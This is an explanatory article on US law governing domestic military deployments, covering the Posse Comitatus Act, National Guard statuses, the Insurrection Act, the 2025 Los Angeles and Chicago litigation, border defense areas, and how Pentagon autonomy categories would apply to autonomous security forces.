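# Domestic military deployment law and autonomous security forces

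## What counts as a domestic deployment, and what is an autonomous security force?

A domestic deployment is the use of a country's armed forces inside its own borders. Much of it is uncontroversial, as when soldiers fill sandbags or fly people out of a flood. The contested cases are those in which soldiers do the work of police, and many countries restrict these by law. In the United States the main restriction is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law without express legal authority. (A posse comitatus was the body of people a sheriff could summon to help enforce the law.)

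Voss's *Tracking Domestic Deployments of the U.S. Military*, a running record on the legal site Lawfare, counts federal missions by National Guard, Reserve and active-duty troops inside the country since 2017. It leaves out disaster relief and missions that a state governor runs without federal involvement. It also marks whether the troops did anything that amounts to law enforcement, which the statutes describe with the phrase "execute the laws". Voss draws the list of such activities from Pentagon rules, a federal statute and the tests that courts use. The list includes arrests, searches, stopping a car, questioning a possible witness, following someone, staffing a checkpoint, controlling a crowd and performing "security functions". A soldier who stands at the door of a federal building during a protest may therefore be doing police work without arresting anyone.

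An autonomous security force is made up of machines that patrol, detain or use force, and that choose at least some of their actions without a person deciding each one. A machine at that door would be part of such a force if it chose for itself whom to block, whom to follow or when to spray an irritant. The armed forces are reorganizing around machines with this kind of independence. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a single headquarters for its drones and robots in initial operation by October 2027, although the new command's stated mission is warfare, not policing.

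### Soldiers and police

Soldiers and police both carry arms for the state, but they prepare for different things. In *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement*, Angeloni and Tremitiere (2026) write that soldiers train to use maximum force against foreign adversaries, while police train to calm situations down and enforce the law within limits on force and searches. DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies the governance of security forces, similarly contrasts police as experts in minimum force with soldiers as experts in maximum force. A piece in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, traces the difference to the setting, since police deal with members of the community they serve and so should use force only as a last resort. These accounts describe what the two professions are meant to do, and many police forces fall short of that.

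Soldiers and police also answer to different people. Federal soldiers take orders through a single chain of command that starts with the president, and disobedience is a crime under military law. American police answer to mayors, sheriffs, governors and many separate agencies, and an officer who refuses an order ordinarily risks being fired rather than court-martialed.

The rules on force differ too. Police may use only force that is objectively reasonable in the circumstances, a standard that Protect Democracy's *Why the U.S. military is not a law enforcement organization* takes from the Supreme Court case *Graham v. Connor*. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters whatever those fighters are doing at the time. Soldiers deployed at home follow a third set of rules, called the "rules for the use of force". The political scientist Lindsay Cohn points out, in an essay published alongside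 Voss's tracker on Lawfare, that these vary from one state's National Guard to the next. Police rules also vary by jurisdiction. Voss found that much of this information is not public. A protester outside the federal building could face a line of city police, federal officers and Guard soldiers, each group with its own rules, and have no way of finding out what those rules are.

The Anglo-American tradition of separating military from civilian authority grew out of bad experiences. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 history, *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, goes back to Charles I, who quartered troops in English homes and let military commissioners try civilians after the riots that followed. Parliament made him accept the Petition of Right in 1628, which outlawed both practices. In the next century, Britain stationed soldiers in Boston to police a resentful population,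 and in March 1770 they fired on a crowd and killed five people. The Declaration of Independence listed the king's attempt to set the military above the civil power among the colonists' grievances.

Angeloni and Tremitiere use that history and later episodes to identify dangers that they think recur whenever troops police civilians. Combat training makes excessive force more likely, so a deployment can worsen the unrest it was meant to end. Missions expand beyond what the soldiers prepared for, which leaves both soldiers and police unhappy with the work. Political leaders also become more inclined to use the army against their opponents. Angeloni and Tremitiere write for Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, and chose their cases as illustrations, so the cases are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. They also grant that military force has proved necessary in extreme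 crises that civilian authorities could not handle. The Congressional Research Service describes a trade-off in which too strict a rule may leave an armed revolt such as Shays's Rebellion of 1786 unchecked, while too many exceptions may produce another Boston Massacre.

In the summer of 2020, Cohn and two colleagues showed Americans short descriptions of invented incidents, randomly varying who responded, whether the responders were armed, and whether they kept order or only brought supplies. For political protests, respondents approved of the military markedly less than of the police, even though one of the invented protests was a Black Lives Matter march. For a car-bomb threat, they approved of all responders almost equally. The method measures only relative preferences, not how many people would object outright. Still, people seem to be uneasy about soldiers facing protesters rather than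 about domestic deployment in general.

### The National Guard's three statuses

The National Guard is a more complicated case because either a governor or the president may command its soldiers. Knight (2026), in *Joint Session Testimony*, told Vermont's legislators that this dual role often causes confusion. Three statuses matter most. "Title 32" and "Title 10" refer to parts of the United States Code.

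| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | The governor | The state | No |
| Title 32 | The governor | The federal government | No |
| Title 10 | The president, through the secretary of defense | The federal government | Yes, unless an express exception covers the mission |

Federalization moves a state's Guard from the governor's command to the president's. The best-known case is Little rock in 1957, when Arkansas's governor used the Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school. President Eisenhower federalized the Guard, and its soldiers then protected the students.

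As the table shows, whether the Act applies depends on who commands the troops, not who pays them. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* calls Title 32 a loophole because Guard members in that status may carry out missions at the president's request and on federal pay without being subject to the Act. Guard members posted at the door of the federal building under Title 32 may make arrests if state law permits, but once they are federalized, they may do so only if a statute expressly allows it.

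The three rows are a simplification. Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Duty Statuses* (2026) lists more than two dozen federal provisions under which reservists of all kinds may serve. Nevitt (2025), in *Congress Must Clarify the National Guard's Section 502 Legal Authorities*, treats Section 502(f)(2)(A) of Title 32 as in effect a fourth authority, which has become a means of sending Guard members into other states. The District of Columbia, where federal buildings are most concentrated, is another exception. Its Guard always answers to the president, yet the Justice Department has maintained for years that it can operate in a "militia" status outside the Act.

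Calling soldiers up also does not settle what they may do. Voss distinguishes mobilization authority, the power to bring Guard members onto duty, from mission authority, the legal basis for the particular job. Before 2025, the executive branch in practice treated these as two separate requirements. The administration has since argued in court that some mobilization statutes provide both kinds of authority.

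### Four arrangements of human and machine

People use the word "autonomous" for very different machines. The most developed American vocabulary for them is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive on how the armed forces may develop and use autonomous weapons. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, but as of early December the 2023 text is still the public version. The directive's categories fit the machine at the federal building fairly well, with one or two gaps.

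In the simplest arrangement, a soldier in a nearby van operates the machine remotely, watching through its camera, steering it and pressing the button that releases the irritant. The soldier makes all the decisions. With what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, the soldier picks out a man on the screen, and the machine tracks him and times the spray. In both cases a person chooses the target, which is what people usually mean by a human "in the loop".

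A supervised robot's software picks out someone who has crossed the barrier and starts to act, and it continues unless the soldier watching calls it off. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches this arrangement, a human "on the loop", to the Pentagon's operator-supervised category. A soldier who objects to the use of force must therefore notice what is happening and intervene in time, whereas the operator in the van could prevent it simply by not pressing the button.

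In the third arrangement, no one supervises the robot. Once someone activates it, it selects and engages people by itself. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both this robot and the supervised one. American policy does not forbid unsupervised use. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no rule requires a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the United States has deliberately left without a fixed meaning. A Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would write the phrase into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

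Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it. Supervised weapons that defend an installation are exempt only if they target "materiel", meaning objects such as incoming missiles, so a robot that selected people in a crowd as targets would need both rounds of approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need.

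The Department of Defense's directive leaves gaps when applied to policing. It covers non-lethal force, which presumably includes a robot that sprays protesters, but excludes unarmed platforms. It therefore doesn't cover a robot with a camera and a loudspeaker that follows people and orders them to leave, even though Voss lists both surveillance and crowd control as law enforcement activities. "Autonomous security force" has to be a broader term than "autonomous weapon" to include such robots.

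Which of these arrangements a machine falls under depends as much on policy as on engineering. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission unaided, though their operators have a person make the final decision to strike. If the machine at the door had that capacity, an order could move it from one arrangement to another, and the crowd would see no change.

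In the last arrangement, the guards are human and software assigns their tasks. An AI system combines the camera feeds, ranks the people in the crowd and instructs a soldier to detain the woman in the grey coat by the north steps. This is one form of an AI-directed force, in which an AI system assigns tasks or targets to human or robotic units. Just Security finds it unclear where such planning systems belong among the Pentagon's categories. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system, regardless of what delivers the force. That approach also seems better for the federal building, since a definition limited to robots would exclude this case. The soldier can still refuse to detain the woman, but may not know why the system picked her.

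### Outside limits and the inside limit

Two kinds of restraint apply to any force, human or autonomous, that guards a federal building. The external restraints are the statutes that restrict deployments, the courts that interpret them, and the legislatures that pass laws and approve funding. A president who wants to station troops at the building may invoke what Brookings' *Domestic deployments after Trump v. Illinois* calls the "protective power", a claimed inherent authority to use soldiers to guard federal property, personnel and functions. Opponents can then sue. The Trump administration used this theory to defend its 2025 deployment in Los Angeles, but a federal judge ruled that the deployment violated the Posse Comitatus Act.

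The inside limit is that the people who would have to carry out an order may refuse. Refusal here means any failure to carry out an order because of its content, from open disobedience to deliberate delay. In an early example from 1808, Thomas Jefferson relied on state militia to enforce a trade embargo against merchants in Vermont, but the militiamen were reluctant to act against their neighbours. Their reluctance delayed Jefferson but did not stop him, because he then sent regular troops.

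The inside limit matters a good deal if the Congressional Research Service is right. Its 2018 history found only a handful of known prosecutions under the Posse Comitatus Act and concluded that, in practice, compliance ordinarily results from "military self-restraint". The White House defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" through whom authority passes to accomplish a lawful objective. Any of those individuals might object to an order, and a robot that selects its own actions replaces the last of them, the person who would carry it out.

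Would the outside limits on domestic deployment still hold if nobody in the force could refuse orders? If not, can refusal, or a substitute for it, be built into the machines, the contracts for supplying them or the statutes that govern their use?

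## What does the Posse Comitatus Act forbid, and who enforces it?

Before 1878, a federal marshal who needed help could summon soldiers for a posse, much as a sheriff summoned townsmen. According to the Congressional Research Service, troops in a posse took direction from the marshal, at least in theory, while troops sent against an insurrection took over from civil officials who had lost control. After the Civil War, federal troops stayed in the South and enforced federal law there, including Black men's new voting rights. During the 1876 presidential election, they stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana. Rutherford Hayes, a Republican, won narrowly after disputed counts in those states, and Southern Democrats began working to remove the troops.

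William Kimmel, a congressman from Maryland, introduced the bill in May 1878. He warned that a president could "subject every reluctant commander to the order of any political miscreant" and then provoke the resistance that would excuse the use of force. Judge Charles Breyer quotes the speech in *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025), his ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on troops in Los Angeles. Breyer concedes that principle may not have been the main motive, since the vote on the bill was in many ways about whether Black southerners could vote. The Brennan Center says outright that Congress wanted to keep the army from interfering while white supremacists built Jim Crow, the South's system of racial segregation.

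### The text, phrase by phrase

The Act is a single sentence, section 1385 of Title 18 of the United States Code. This section makes it a crime to willfully use the armed forces to execute the laws without express authority.

The Act now names the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. Congress added the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force in 2021, though Pentagon policy and other statutes already held the Navy and Marines to the same rule. Older documents, such as *Military Support for Customs and Border Protection Along the Southern Border* (2021), therefore quote a shorter list. That document came from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that tells the executive branch what the law permits. The Act does not cover the Coast Guard, because Congress gave it police powers, and it covers the National Guard only while the Guard is federalized. According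 to the Congressional Research Service, the Act also covers off-duty personnel and the armed forces' civilian employees. The Office of Legal Counsel (2025) nevertheless concluded that the Act does not bar military lawyers from working full-time as federal prosecutors or immigration judges, because civilians supervise everything they do in those jobs.

The crime is *using* the military, so the person most exposed to prosecution is whoever gives the order. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests Outside* (2026) takes this view, and adds that who counts as the user depends on who in the chain of command made the decision. If that is right, a private who staffs an illegal checkpoint faces little risk of prosecution under this statute, and so has little personal reason to refuse because of it.

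"Willfully" usually means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An official who acted on a government lawyer's advice could deny knowing that. Breyer held in the Los Angeles case that a mistaken belief in an exception does not excuse a violation, but he was deciding whether to issue an injunction and noted that criminal enforcement was not at issue. A criminal court might well require more before finding a violation willful. The penalty on conviction is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

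Soldiers may enforce the law where the Constitution or Congress has "expressly authorized" it. The Brennan Center counts 26 statutes that authorize it. The most important is the Insurrection Act, which covers rebellions and some other breakdowns of law. Many of the others are narrow or outdated. One lets soldiers remove trespassers from national parks, and another concerns federal timber in Florida.

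It is harder to say whether the Constitution itself expressly authorizes any such use of soldiers. The House's version of the bill had no constitutional exception. The Senate's had one without the word "expressly", and the two chambers settled on an exception that includes it. The Brennan Center concludes that this exception covers nothing, because no clause expressly gives the president power to use soldiers to execute the laws. The executive branch has long disagreed, and much of the Los Angeles case depended on this question.

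### What counts as executing the laws

The Act does not define "execute the laws", so courts have developed three tests. A deployment that fails any of them is unlawful unless an exception applies.

Under one test for violations of the Act, soldiers may not take a direct, active part in law enforcement. In *United States v. Kahn* (1994), the Navy supplied ships and backup for the search of a vessel carrying illegal drugs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this was lawful.

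Under the second test, military involvement is forbidden if it "pervades" the work of civilian authorities. In *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), naval investigators ran an operation to find people sharing child pornography, and their findings formed the basis for a search warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this involvement pervaded civilian law enforcement. By contrast, the Eleventh Circuit found no violation in *United States v. Bacon* (1988), where a single army officer took part in a local drug investigation.

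Under a third test, the military may not exercise "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory" power, which means soldiers may not give civilians orders, forbid them to do things or physically constrain them. In *United States v. Yunis* (1991), the Navy housed and transported a prisoner for the FBI. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia considered the Navy's role passive because the prisoner was already in the FBI's custody.

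Breyer thinks all three tests depend on whether the military executed the law or actively helped to, rather than helping indirectly. This is partly right, but the tests cover different conduct. *Dreyer* shows that military investigators can break the rule by gathering evidence, without stopping or commanding anybody.

Under the military purpose doctrine, troops may do things that look like policing or help the police if their main purpose is military and they are not acting to execute the laws. In *United States v. Chon* (2000), civilians stole two trucks and some copper wire from a naval installation, and naval investigators interviewed people and searched for the property off the base. The Ninth Circuit allowed this because the navy was protecting its own equipment. It took the same view in *United States v. Hitchcock* (2002), where a civilian had supplied LSD to people on a base, and military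 investigators watched him and joined the search of his home.

These results are sensible, since a navy should be able to look for its own stolen trucks. But the government is usually the one describing the purpose, and it can describe almost any task that soldiers perform as military.

### Los Angeles, 2025

In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, the Trump administration sent about 4,000 federalized National Guard soldiers and 700 Marines to the area under a command called Task Force 51. That August, Breyer held a three-day trial on whether the troops' actions there violated the Posse Comitatus Act, which was a separate question from whether the president could lawfully federalize the Guard.

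The commanders began with the ordinary understanding of the Act, and everyone at an Army briefing on 7 June agreed when a senior official said that federalized soldiers could not do law enforcement. Training slides listed twelve forbidden functions. Then the Pentagon's leadership sent word that four of them (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) were permissible if the troops were protecting federal property, personnel or functions. Nobody put this in writing at first. An Army representative also coached federal agencies to write "protection" instead of "security" in their requests for troops.

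Troops accompanied about three-quarters of Immigration and Customs Enforcement's operations in and around the city until mid-July. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found a systematic violation of the Act but did not condemn everything the troops had done.

| Where | What the troops did | Breyer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach, 13 June | Blocked a road while federal agents went to a house to look for a man who had thrown rocks | Unlawful |
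| Mecca, 18 June | Sent over 300 soldiers to form a perimeter at a marijuana farm, in support of about 200 agents | Unlawful |
| MacArthur Park, 7 July | Waited in military vehicles and staffed traffic control points while agents marched through the park as a "show of presence" | Unlawful |
| Carpinteria, 10 July | Blocked traffic so that agents could raid a cannabis farm faster | Unlawful |
| Wilshire Federal Building, 12 June | Handcuffed a veteran who tried to enter, and held him for about 25 minutes until federal officers came | Too isolated to violate the Act |
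| Federal buildings generally | Stood guard | No unlawful policing shown |

The Marine who handcuffed the veteran came closest to making an arrest but acted lawfully, while the soldiers who sat in vehicles at the edge of a park broke the law. The difference was mostly one of scale and planning. Breyer reasoned that repeated shows of force exerted compulsory power over the public, and that troops who matched or outnumbered the agents pervaded the agents' work. By this reasoning, a soldier who guards the door of a federal building is probably acting lawfully, but a column of soldiers that follows federal agents around a city risks violating the Act.

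The government's main defence was that the president had a "protective power", a claim its lawyers based on two old Supreme Court cases. *In re Neagle* (1890) shielded a marshal who had killed a man attacking a Supreme Court justice, and the Court remarked in passing that a president could send soldiers to guard the mail. *In re Debs* (1895), which arose from a national railway strike, contains similar remarks about the army. Breyer answered that neither case decided when a president may use soldiers to execute the laws. He put more weight on *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Justice Jackson wrote there that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and Breyer thought the Act made that will clear enough.

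Breyer's reading of the text is stronger, but the history is less one-sided than his opinion suggests. In a 1970 letter reproduced by Just Security, an Army lawyer asserted an inherent authority to protect government property and maintained that the Act does not bar it. A later House report, quoted in another Just Security essay, lists threats to federal property among the situations in which the military may act. So lawyers in more than one branch of government had assumed that some such power existed. But the Army lawyer also required that civilian police be used first and be unable to control the situation. Breyer found that police and sheriff's deputies had kept control in Los Angeles, and the government argued at trial that it could deploy troops without any actual threat. The 2025 deployment therefore also went beyond the power claimed in 1970. The Supreme Court has not settled the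 matter. According to the Center for Immigration Studies' *Can President Trump Use the Military to Protect ICE Personnel from Attack*, which favours the government's position, the Court's December 2025 decision in *Trump v. Illinois* only acknowledged that the executive branch has long asserted the power.

Breyer ordered the Pentagon to stop using troops in California for arrests, searches, patrols, crowd control and similar work. He did not order the troops to leave, and he delayed the injunction until 12 September so that the government could appeal. The Ninth Circuit's *Order* (2025) suspended the injunction before that date, on the Thursday after the ruling (The Signal, *Appeals court temporarily lifts restrictions on Trump’s LA National Guard deployment*, 2025). This kind of stay preserves the status quo while the judges consider the case, and it does not decide who is right.

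The government's lawyers continued the appeal that December in *Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2025). By the following February the deployment was over. In *Defendants-Appellants' Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the Justice Department sought to drop two appeals about the federalization of the Guard, but not the Posse Comitatus appeal. The Ninth Circuit has since held that the federalization was probably illegal (Somin, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*). The Posse Comitatus appeal appears to remain undecided.

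### National defense areas

At the Mexican border, the administration has used the military purpose doctrine on a much larger scale. Since April 2025 it has created six "national defense areas" in California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas. Civilian agencies transfer federal land to the Pentagon, which attaches it to an existing base such as Fort Bliss or Fort Huachuca. Anyone who then crosses the border there is also trespassing on a military installation. Courts have long held that soldiers may arrest civilians for crimes on a base, so the transfer gives the army, as well as the Border Patrol, grounds to arrest people who cross.

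In April 2026 the Pentagon's general counsel asked what happens if the trespasser leaves the area before the soldiers catch up. The Office of Legal Counsel replied on 14 August that soldiers may make the arrest just outside the boundary. Its memo starts from the settled rule about crimes on a base and cites a 2015 statute, section 2672 of Title 10, which allows the Pentagon to designate military personnel to enforce federal law on its property. It also cites cases in which military investigators acted off base, including *Chon*, *Hitchcock* and *Applewhite v. U.S. Air Force* (1993). In *Applewhite*, investigators caught an airman in a drug sting and briefly detained his civilian wife. The memo concludes that an arrest a few steps beyond the boundary serves the same military purpose as an arrest inside it, which is to protect military property.

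One objection to this is that section 2672 mentions duty outside military property only for civilian officers, which suggests that soldiers must stay inside. The memo answers that Congress was limiting where the Pentagon may post soldiers and did not mean to forbid a short chase. A soldier who sees someone trying to set fire to military property could surely follow the arsonist off the property. Another objection is that much of the land is empty desert, so a person walking across it threatens nothing military. The memo replies that soldiers cannot tell in advance who is a migrant and who is scouting for an attack, and that the statute protects all Pentagon property, whether or not anyone uses it.

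The arsonist example is persuasive, but national defense areas are a harder case. In *Chon* and *Hitchcock*, the military had an interest independent of law enforcement, because somebody had taken its trucks or was supplying drugs to people on its base. In a national defense area, the military's interest is in keeping people off land that the government gave it largely to stop people from crossing. The memo's account of the facts opens with the president's efforts to strengthen immigration enforcement. If transferring land is enough to create a military purpose, the executive branch can create an exception to the Act wherever it controls suitable land. A critique published by Lawfare argues that the memo's analysis of the Act is wrong and that its logic has dangerous consequences.

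The memo covers only the "immediate vicinity" of an area and reaches no conclusion about arrests made long afterwards or far away. It assumes that the land transfers were lawful and that the soldiers have probable cause. It notes that Congress could restrict the areas by statute or by withholding money. No court has yet interpreted section 2672, and courts owe the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions no deference. Within the executive branch, however, the memo is likely to govern what soldiers do until a court disagrees.

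### Two prosecutions since 1878

The Office of Legal Counsel knows of only two prosecutions under the Posse Comitatus Act. Both date from 1879, and the defendants, both Army officers, were most likely acquitted. It seems nobody has ever gone to prison for breaking the Act.

Only federal prosecutors can bring charges under the Posse Comitatus Act, and they belong to the executive branch, which also commands the troops. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out this conflict of interest. Once the Justice Department has advised the Pentagon that a practice is lawful, it seems unlikely to prosecute an official for following that advice, at least until a new administration takes office.

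Private citizens can do little to enforce the Act. Neither side in the Los Angeles case disputed that it gives injured people no right to sue for damages. Criminal defendants sometimes ask a court to throw out evidence that soldiers helped to gather, but the Congressional Research Service found that they rarely succeed. That remedy also doesn't help people like the woman with a megaphone whom soldiers turned away from the roadblock at Carpinteria, unless a prosecutor charges them with a crime.

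A state government can do more to enforce the Act, though not easily. Breyer found that California could sue because the troops had intruded on policing, which is traditionally a state power. He rejected the state's other grounds for suing because it had not tied its extra police costs to any particular violation and its claims of "chaos" and "fear" among residents were too vague. California also had to argue that the Pentagon had acted entirely outside its legal powers, a type of claim that Brett Kavanaugh, when he was an appeals judge, compared to a Hail Mary pass. The government argued that courts could not issue an injunction under the Act because it is a criminal statute. If higher courts agree, the main way to enforce the Act will be criminal prosecution, which has apparently never produced a conviction.

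The remaining enforcers are the armed forces themselves. The Congressional Research Service's view is that compliance ordinarily comes from military self-restraint, and events in Los Angeles give this some support. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded Task Force 51, objected to the first plan for MacArthur Park, which would have put military vehicles on the road through the middle of the park on Father's Day. He worried about the crowds and about placing his troops where agents would be enforcing the law. A senior Homeland Security official questioned his loyalty to the country. The operation took place three weeks later with the vehicles outside the park, so his objection had some effect, but Breyer held that the revised version was also unlawful.

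Self-restraint also depends on what soldiers believe the law is. The officers at the June briefing knew the rule, but the task force departed from it once the Pentagon announced an exception. Troops had instructions to report violations of their rules on force, including violations of the Act, but no one is known to have done so. Perhaps few saw anything to report, since their superiors had told them they could lawfully control crowds and traffic.

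## When may a US president lawfully send troops into American cities?

The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply where Congress has expressly authorized soldiers to enforce the law. The broadest authorization is the Insurrection Act, a group of provisions that Congress developed between 1792 and 1871, now sections 251 to 255 of Title 10. Presidents have also claimed they can deploy troops by calling up the National Guard under a 1908 statute, now section 12406 of Title 10, by asking friendly governors to supply Guard members, or by using power that comes directly from the Constitution. The Trump administration has tried all three of these alternatives since June 2025, but it has not invoked the Insurrection Act.

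### The Insurrection Act

The Act lets a president use the regular armed forces, the federalized National Guard, or both. It has four triggers.

| Provision | Who must ask | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251 | The state legislature, or the governor if the legislature cannot meet | An insurrection against the state's government |
| Section 252 | Nobody | Obstruction or rebellion that, in the president's view, makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts |
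| Section 253(1) | Nobody | Violence or conspiracy that deprives a group of people of constitutional rights, which the state cannot or will not protect |
| Section 253(2) | Nobody | Violence or conspiracy that obstructs federal law or impedes the course of justice |

Section 251 applies when a state government asks for help. According to Civic Source's *Title 10, Chapter 13*, a governor may make the request only "if the legislature cannot be convened". Mayors have no formal role. The state also decides how many militia members it wants from other states.

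Sections 252 and 253 do not require a request from the state, so a president can use them over a governor's objection. Section 252 sets a fairly high bar because it requires that enforcing the law through the courts be impracticable. A protest that delays a few arrests would not seem to meet it, since judges can still issue warrants and marshals can still carry them out.

Section 253 dates from 1871, when Congress was trying to protect Black southerners from the Ku Klux Klan. Its first paragraph fits that purpose closely. (The phrase "domestic violence" in the section means rioting, not violence in the home.) The second paragraph is much broader, because it can apply even when nobody has lost any rights and the state has not failed at anything. Read literally, it would cover two people who agree to chain themselves to the doors of a federal building. Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection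 Act’s Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, argue from the Act's drafting history that presidents have considerably less freedom than the literal reading suggests.

Section 254 requires a proclamation whichever trigger a president chooses. The proclamation must order the insurgents to go home peaceably "within a limited time", according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Proclamation to disperse*, but the section sets no minimum wait. The Act also sets no deadline for withdrawing the troops and gives Congress no vote on whether they stay.

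President Eisenhower used sections 252 and 253, then numbered differently, at Little Rock in 1957. Arkansas's governor was resisting a federal court's desegregation order and would not ask for help. On 23 September, Eisenhower ordered the mob outside Central High School to disperse. When people gathered again the next morning, he federalized the Arkansas Guard and sent about 1,000 paratroopers. It is hard to think of a better fit for the Act, since a court had ruled, a mob was defeating the ruling by force, and the state had failed to protect the students.

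In 1992, riots broke out in Los Angeles after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. More than 50 people died. Governor Pete Wilson asked for federal troops, and President George H. W. Bush federalized the California Guard and sent soldiers and Marines. Bush issued the proclamation warning rioters to disperse on the same day as the deployment order, so the warning was little more than a formality.

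Fifteen presidents have invoked the Act, in about 30 crises. As of early December 2026, nobody has invoked it since 1992.

### Section 12406 and the first Los Angeles rulings

In June 2025 the administration relied on section 12406 instead. As Somin quotes it, a president may federalize the Guard if a foreign nation invades or threatens to, if there is a rebellion against the federal government or a danger of one, or if the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The statute covers only the National Guard, so it could not justify sending the Marines who also went to Los Angeles.

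Federalized Guard soldiers deployed in the city on 8 June. California sued the next day, and the Pentagon called up another 2,000 soldiers that same day, according to a later order from the Northern District of California (2025). On 12 June, Judge Breyer issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a court can impose before hearing the full case. He thought California would probably win because none of the three conditions existed.

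A week later, in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), three Ninth Circuit judges suspended Breyer's order while the government appealed. They rejected the administration's claim that courts may not review such a decision at all, but they held that the president's decision had only to reflect "a colorable assessment of the facts and law within a range of honest judgment", where "colorable" means plausible on its face. They also declined to read "unable" as requiring total or near-total interference with federal law enforcement. On that basis they expected the government to win its appeal under the third condition, but they had not yet made a final ruling.

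The decision soon affected other cities. In October, the Ninth Circuit's *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025) repeated the test in considering the federalization of the Guard for Portland. Two days later, the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the Los Angeles case before a larger group of judges, and Judge Ronald Gould dissented. Law&Crime quotes his warning that the rule gave presidents "an almost unfettered ability to deploy American troops into our cities". He found it hard to imagine a likely situation in which a president would fail the test.

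On 10 December, Breyer issued a preliminary injunction, which can last until a case ends, and ordered the administration to return the Guard to Governor Gavin Newsom's control. The Ninth Circuit put that part of the order on hold two days later. By then a case from Chicago had reached the Supreme Court.

### What "regular forces" means

After protests against immigration enforcement in Chicago, the administration federalized Guard members from Illinois and Texas, and Judge April Perry blocked the deployment in October 2025. Both sides had assumed that the statute's phrase "regular forces" meant civilian law enforcement, such as immigration agents, but Perry looked at how people used the phrase when Congress enacted the statute. Law Dork's *Supreme Court, on a 6-3 vote, rejects Trump's effort* reports that she found several sources in which it meant professional soldiers and sailors, as opposed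 to militiamen who took up arms only in emergencies.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, called the question "thorny and complex" and did not decide it. The court still ruled against the administration because there was too little evidence that protesters had significantly impeded federal agents. Even at the Supreme Court, both sides began with the civilian reading. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* credits Marty Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, with changing the course of the case. He filed a brief supporting Perry's interpretation, and the justices then asked both sides to address it.

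On 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to lift Perry's order. Five of the justices in the majority reasoned that "regular forces" likely means the regular military, so a president can federalize the Guard under the third condition only if he is unable to execute the laws with the military. They also reasoned that this condition likely applies only where the military could lawfully execute the laws. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids the military from doing so without express authority, and the administration had not identified any for Illinois.

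The government answered the point about authority by arguing that if the law prevented the president from using the army in Chicago, he was "unable" to execute the laws with the army and could therefore call up the Guard. If the Court had accepted this, the Posse Comitatus Act's restriction on using the army would have become a legal basis for sending soldiers into cities.

The Court's interpretation oddly requires a president to consider the professional army before turning to part-time local soldiers. Just Security explains that this order made more sense in 1908, when state militias had a reputation for poor discipline and unnecessary bloodshed. The interpretation also leaves the third condition with very little use. The Insurrection Act already lets a president who has properly invoked it federalize the Guard, and without it a president will rarely have another lawful way to use the army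 for law enforcement.

Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the outcome on a narrower ground. In his view, the president had not yet determined that he was unable to execute the laws with the military, but could fix that omission by making a new determination. Justices Alito and Thomas dissented and accepted nearly all of the government's arguments. Justice Gorsuch also dissented, but wanted fuller argument on when, if ever, the Constitution allows professional soldiers to enforce the law at home.

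The Court was deciding only whether to suspend Perry's order while the litigation continued. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* quotes the majority's qualification, "At this preliminary stage". Still, Trump soon announced that he would withdraw the federalized Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, though he said troops might return in a "much different and stronger form".

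### Was there a rebellion in Los Angeles?

*Trump v. Illinois* did not address the statute's condition about rebellion. The Ninth Circuit did so on 23 October 2026, long after the Guard had left. The Justice Department had tried to drop its appeals over the federalization, but the judges ruled anyway, two to one.

Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports that the majority upheld a preliminary injunction and found a violation of the separation of powers. A press release from California's governor, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), quotes the majority as saying that the president's assertion of a rebellion was not even "a colorable assessment". The court ruled that the federalization was *likely* illegal, as Somin writes, but the governor's office presented this as a final finding of illegality.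 The ruling had little immediate effect because the deployment was over.

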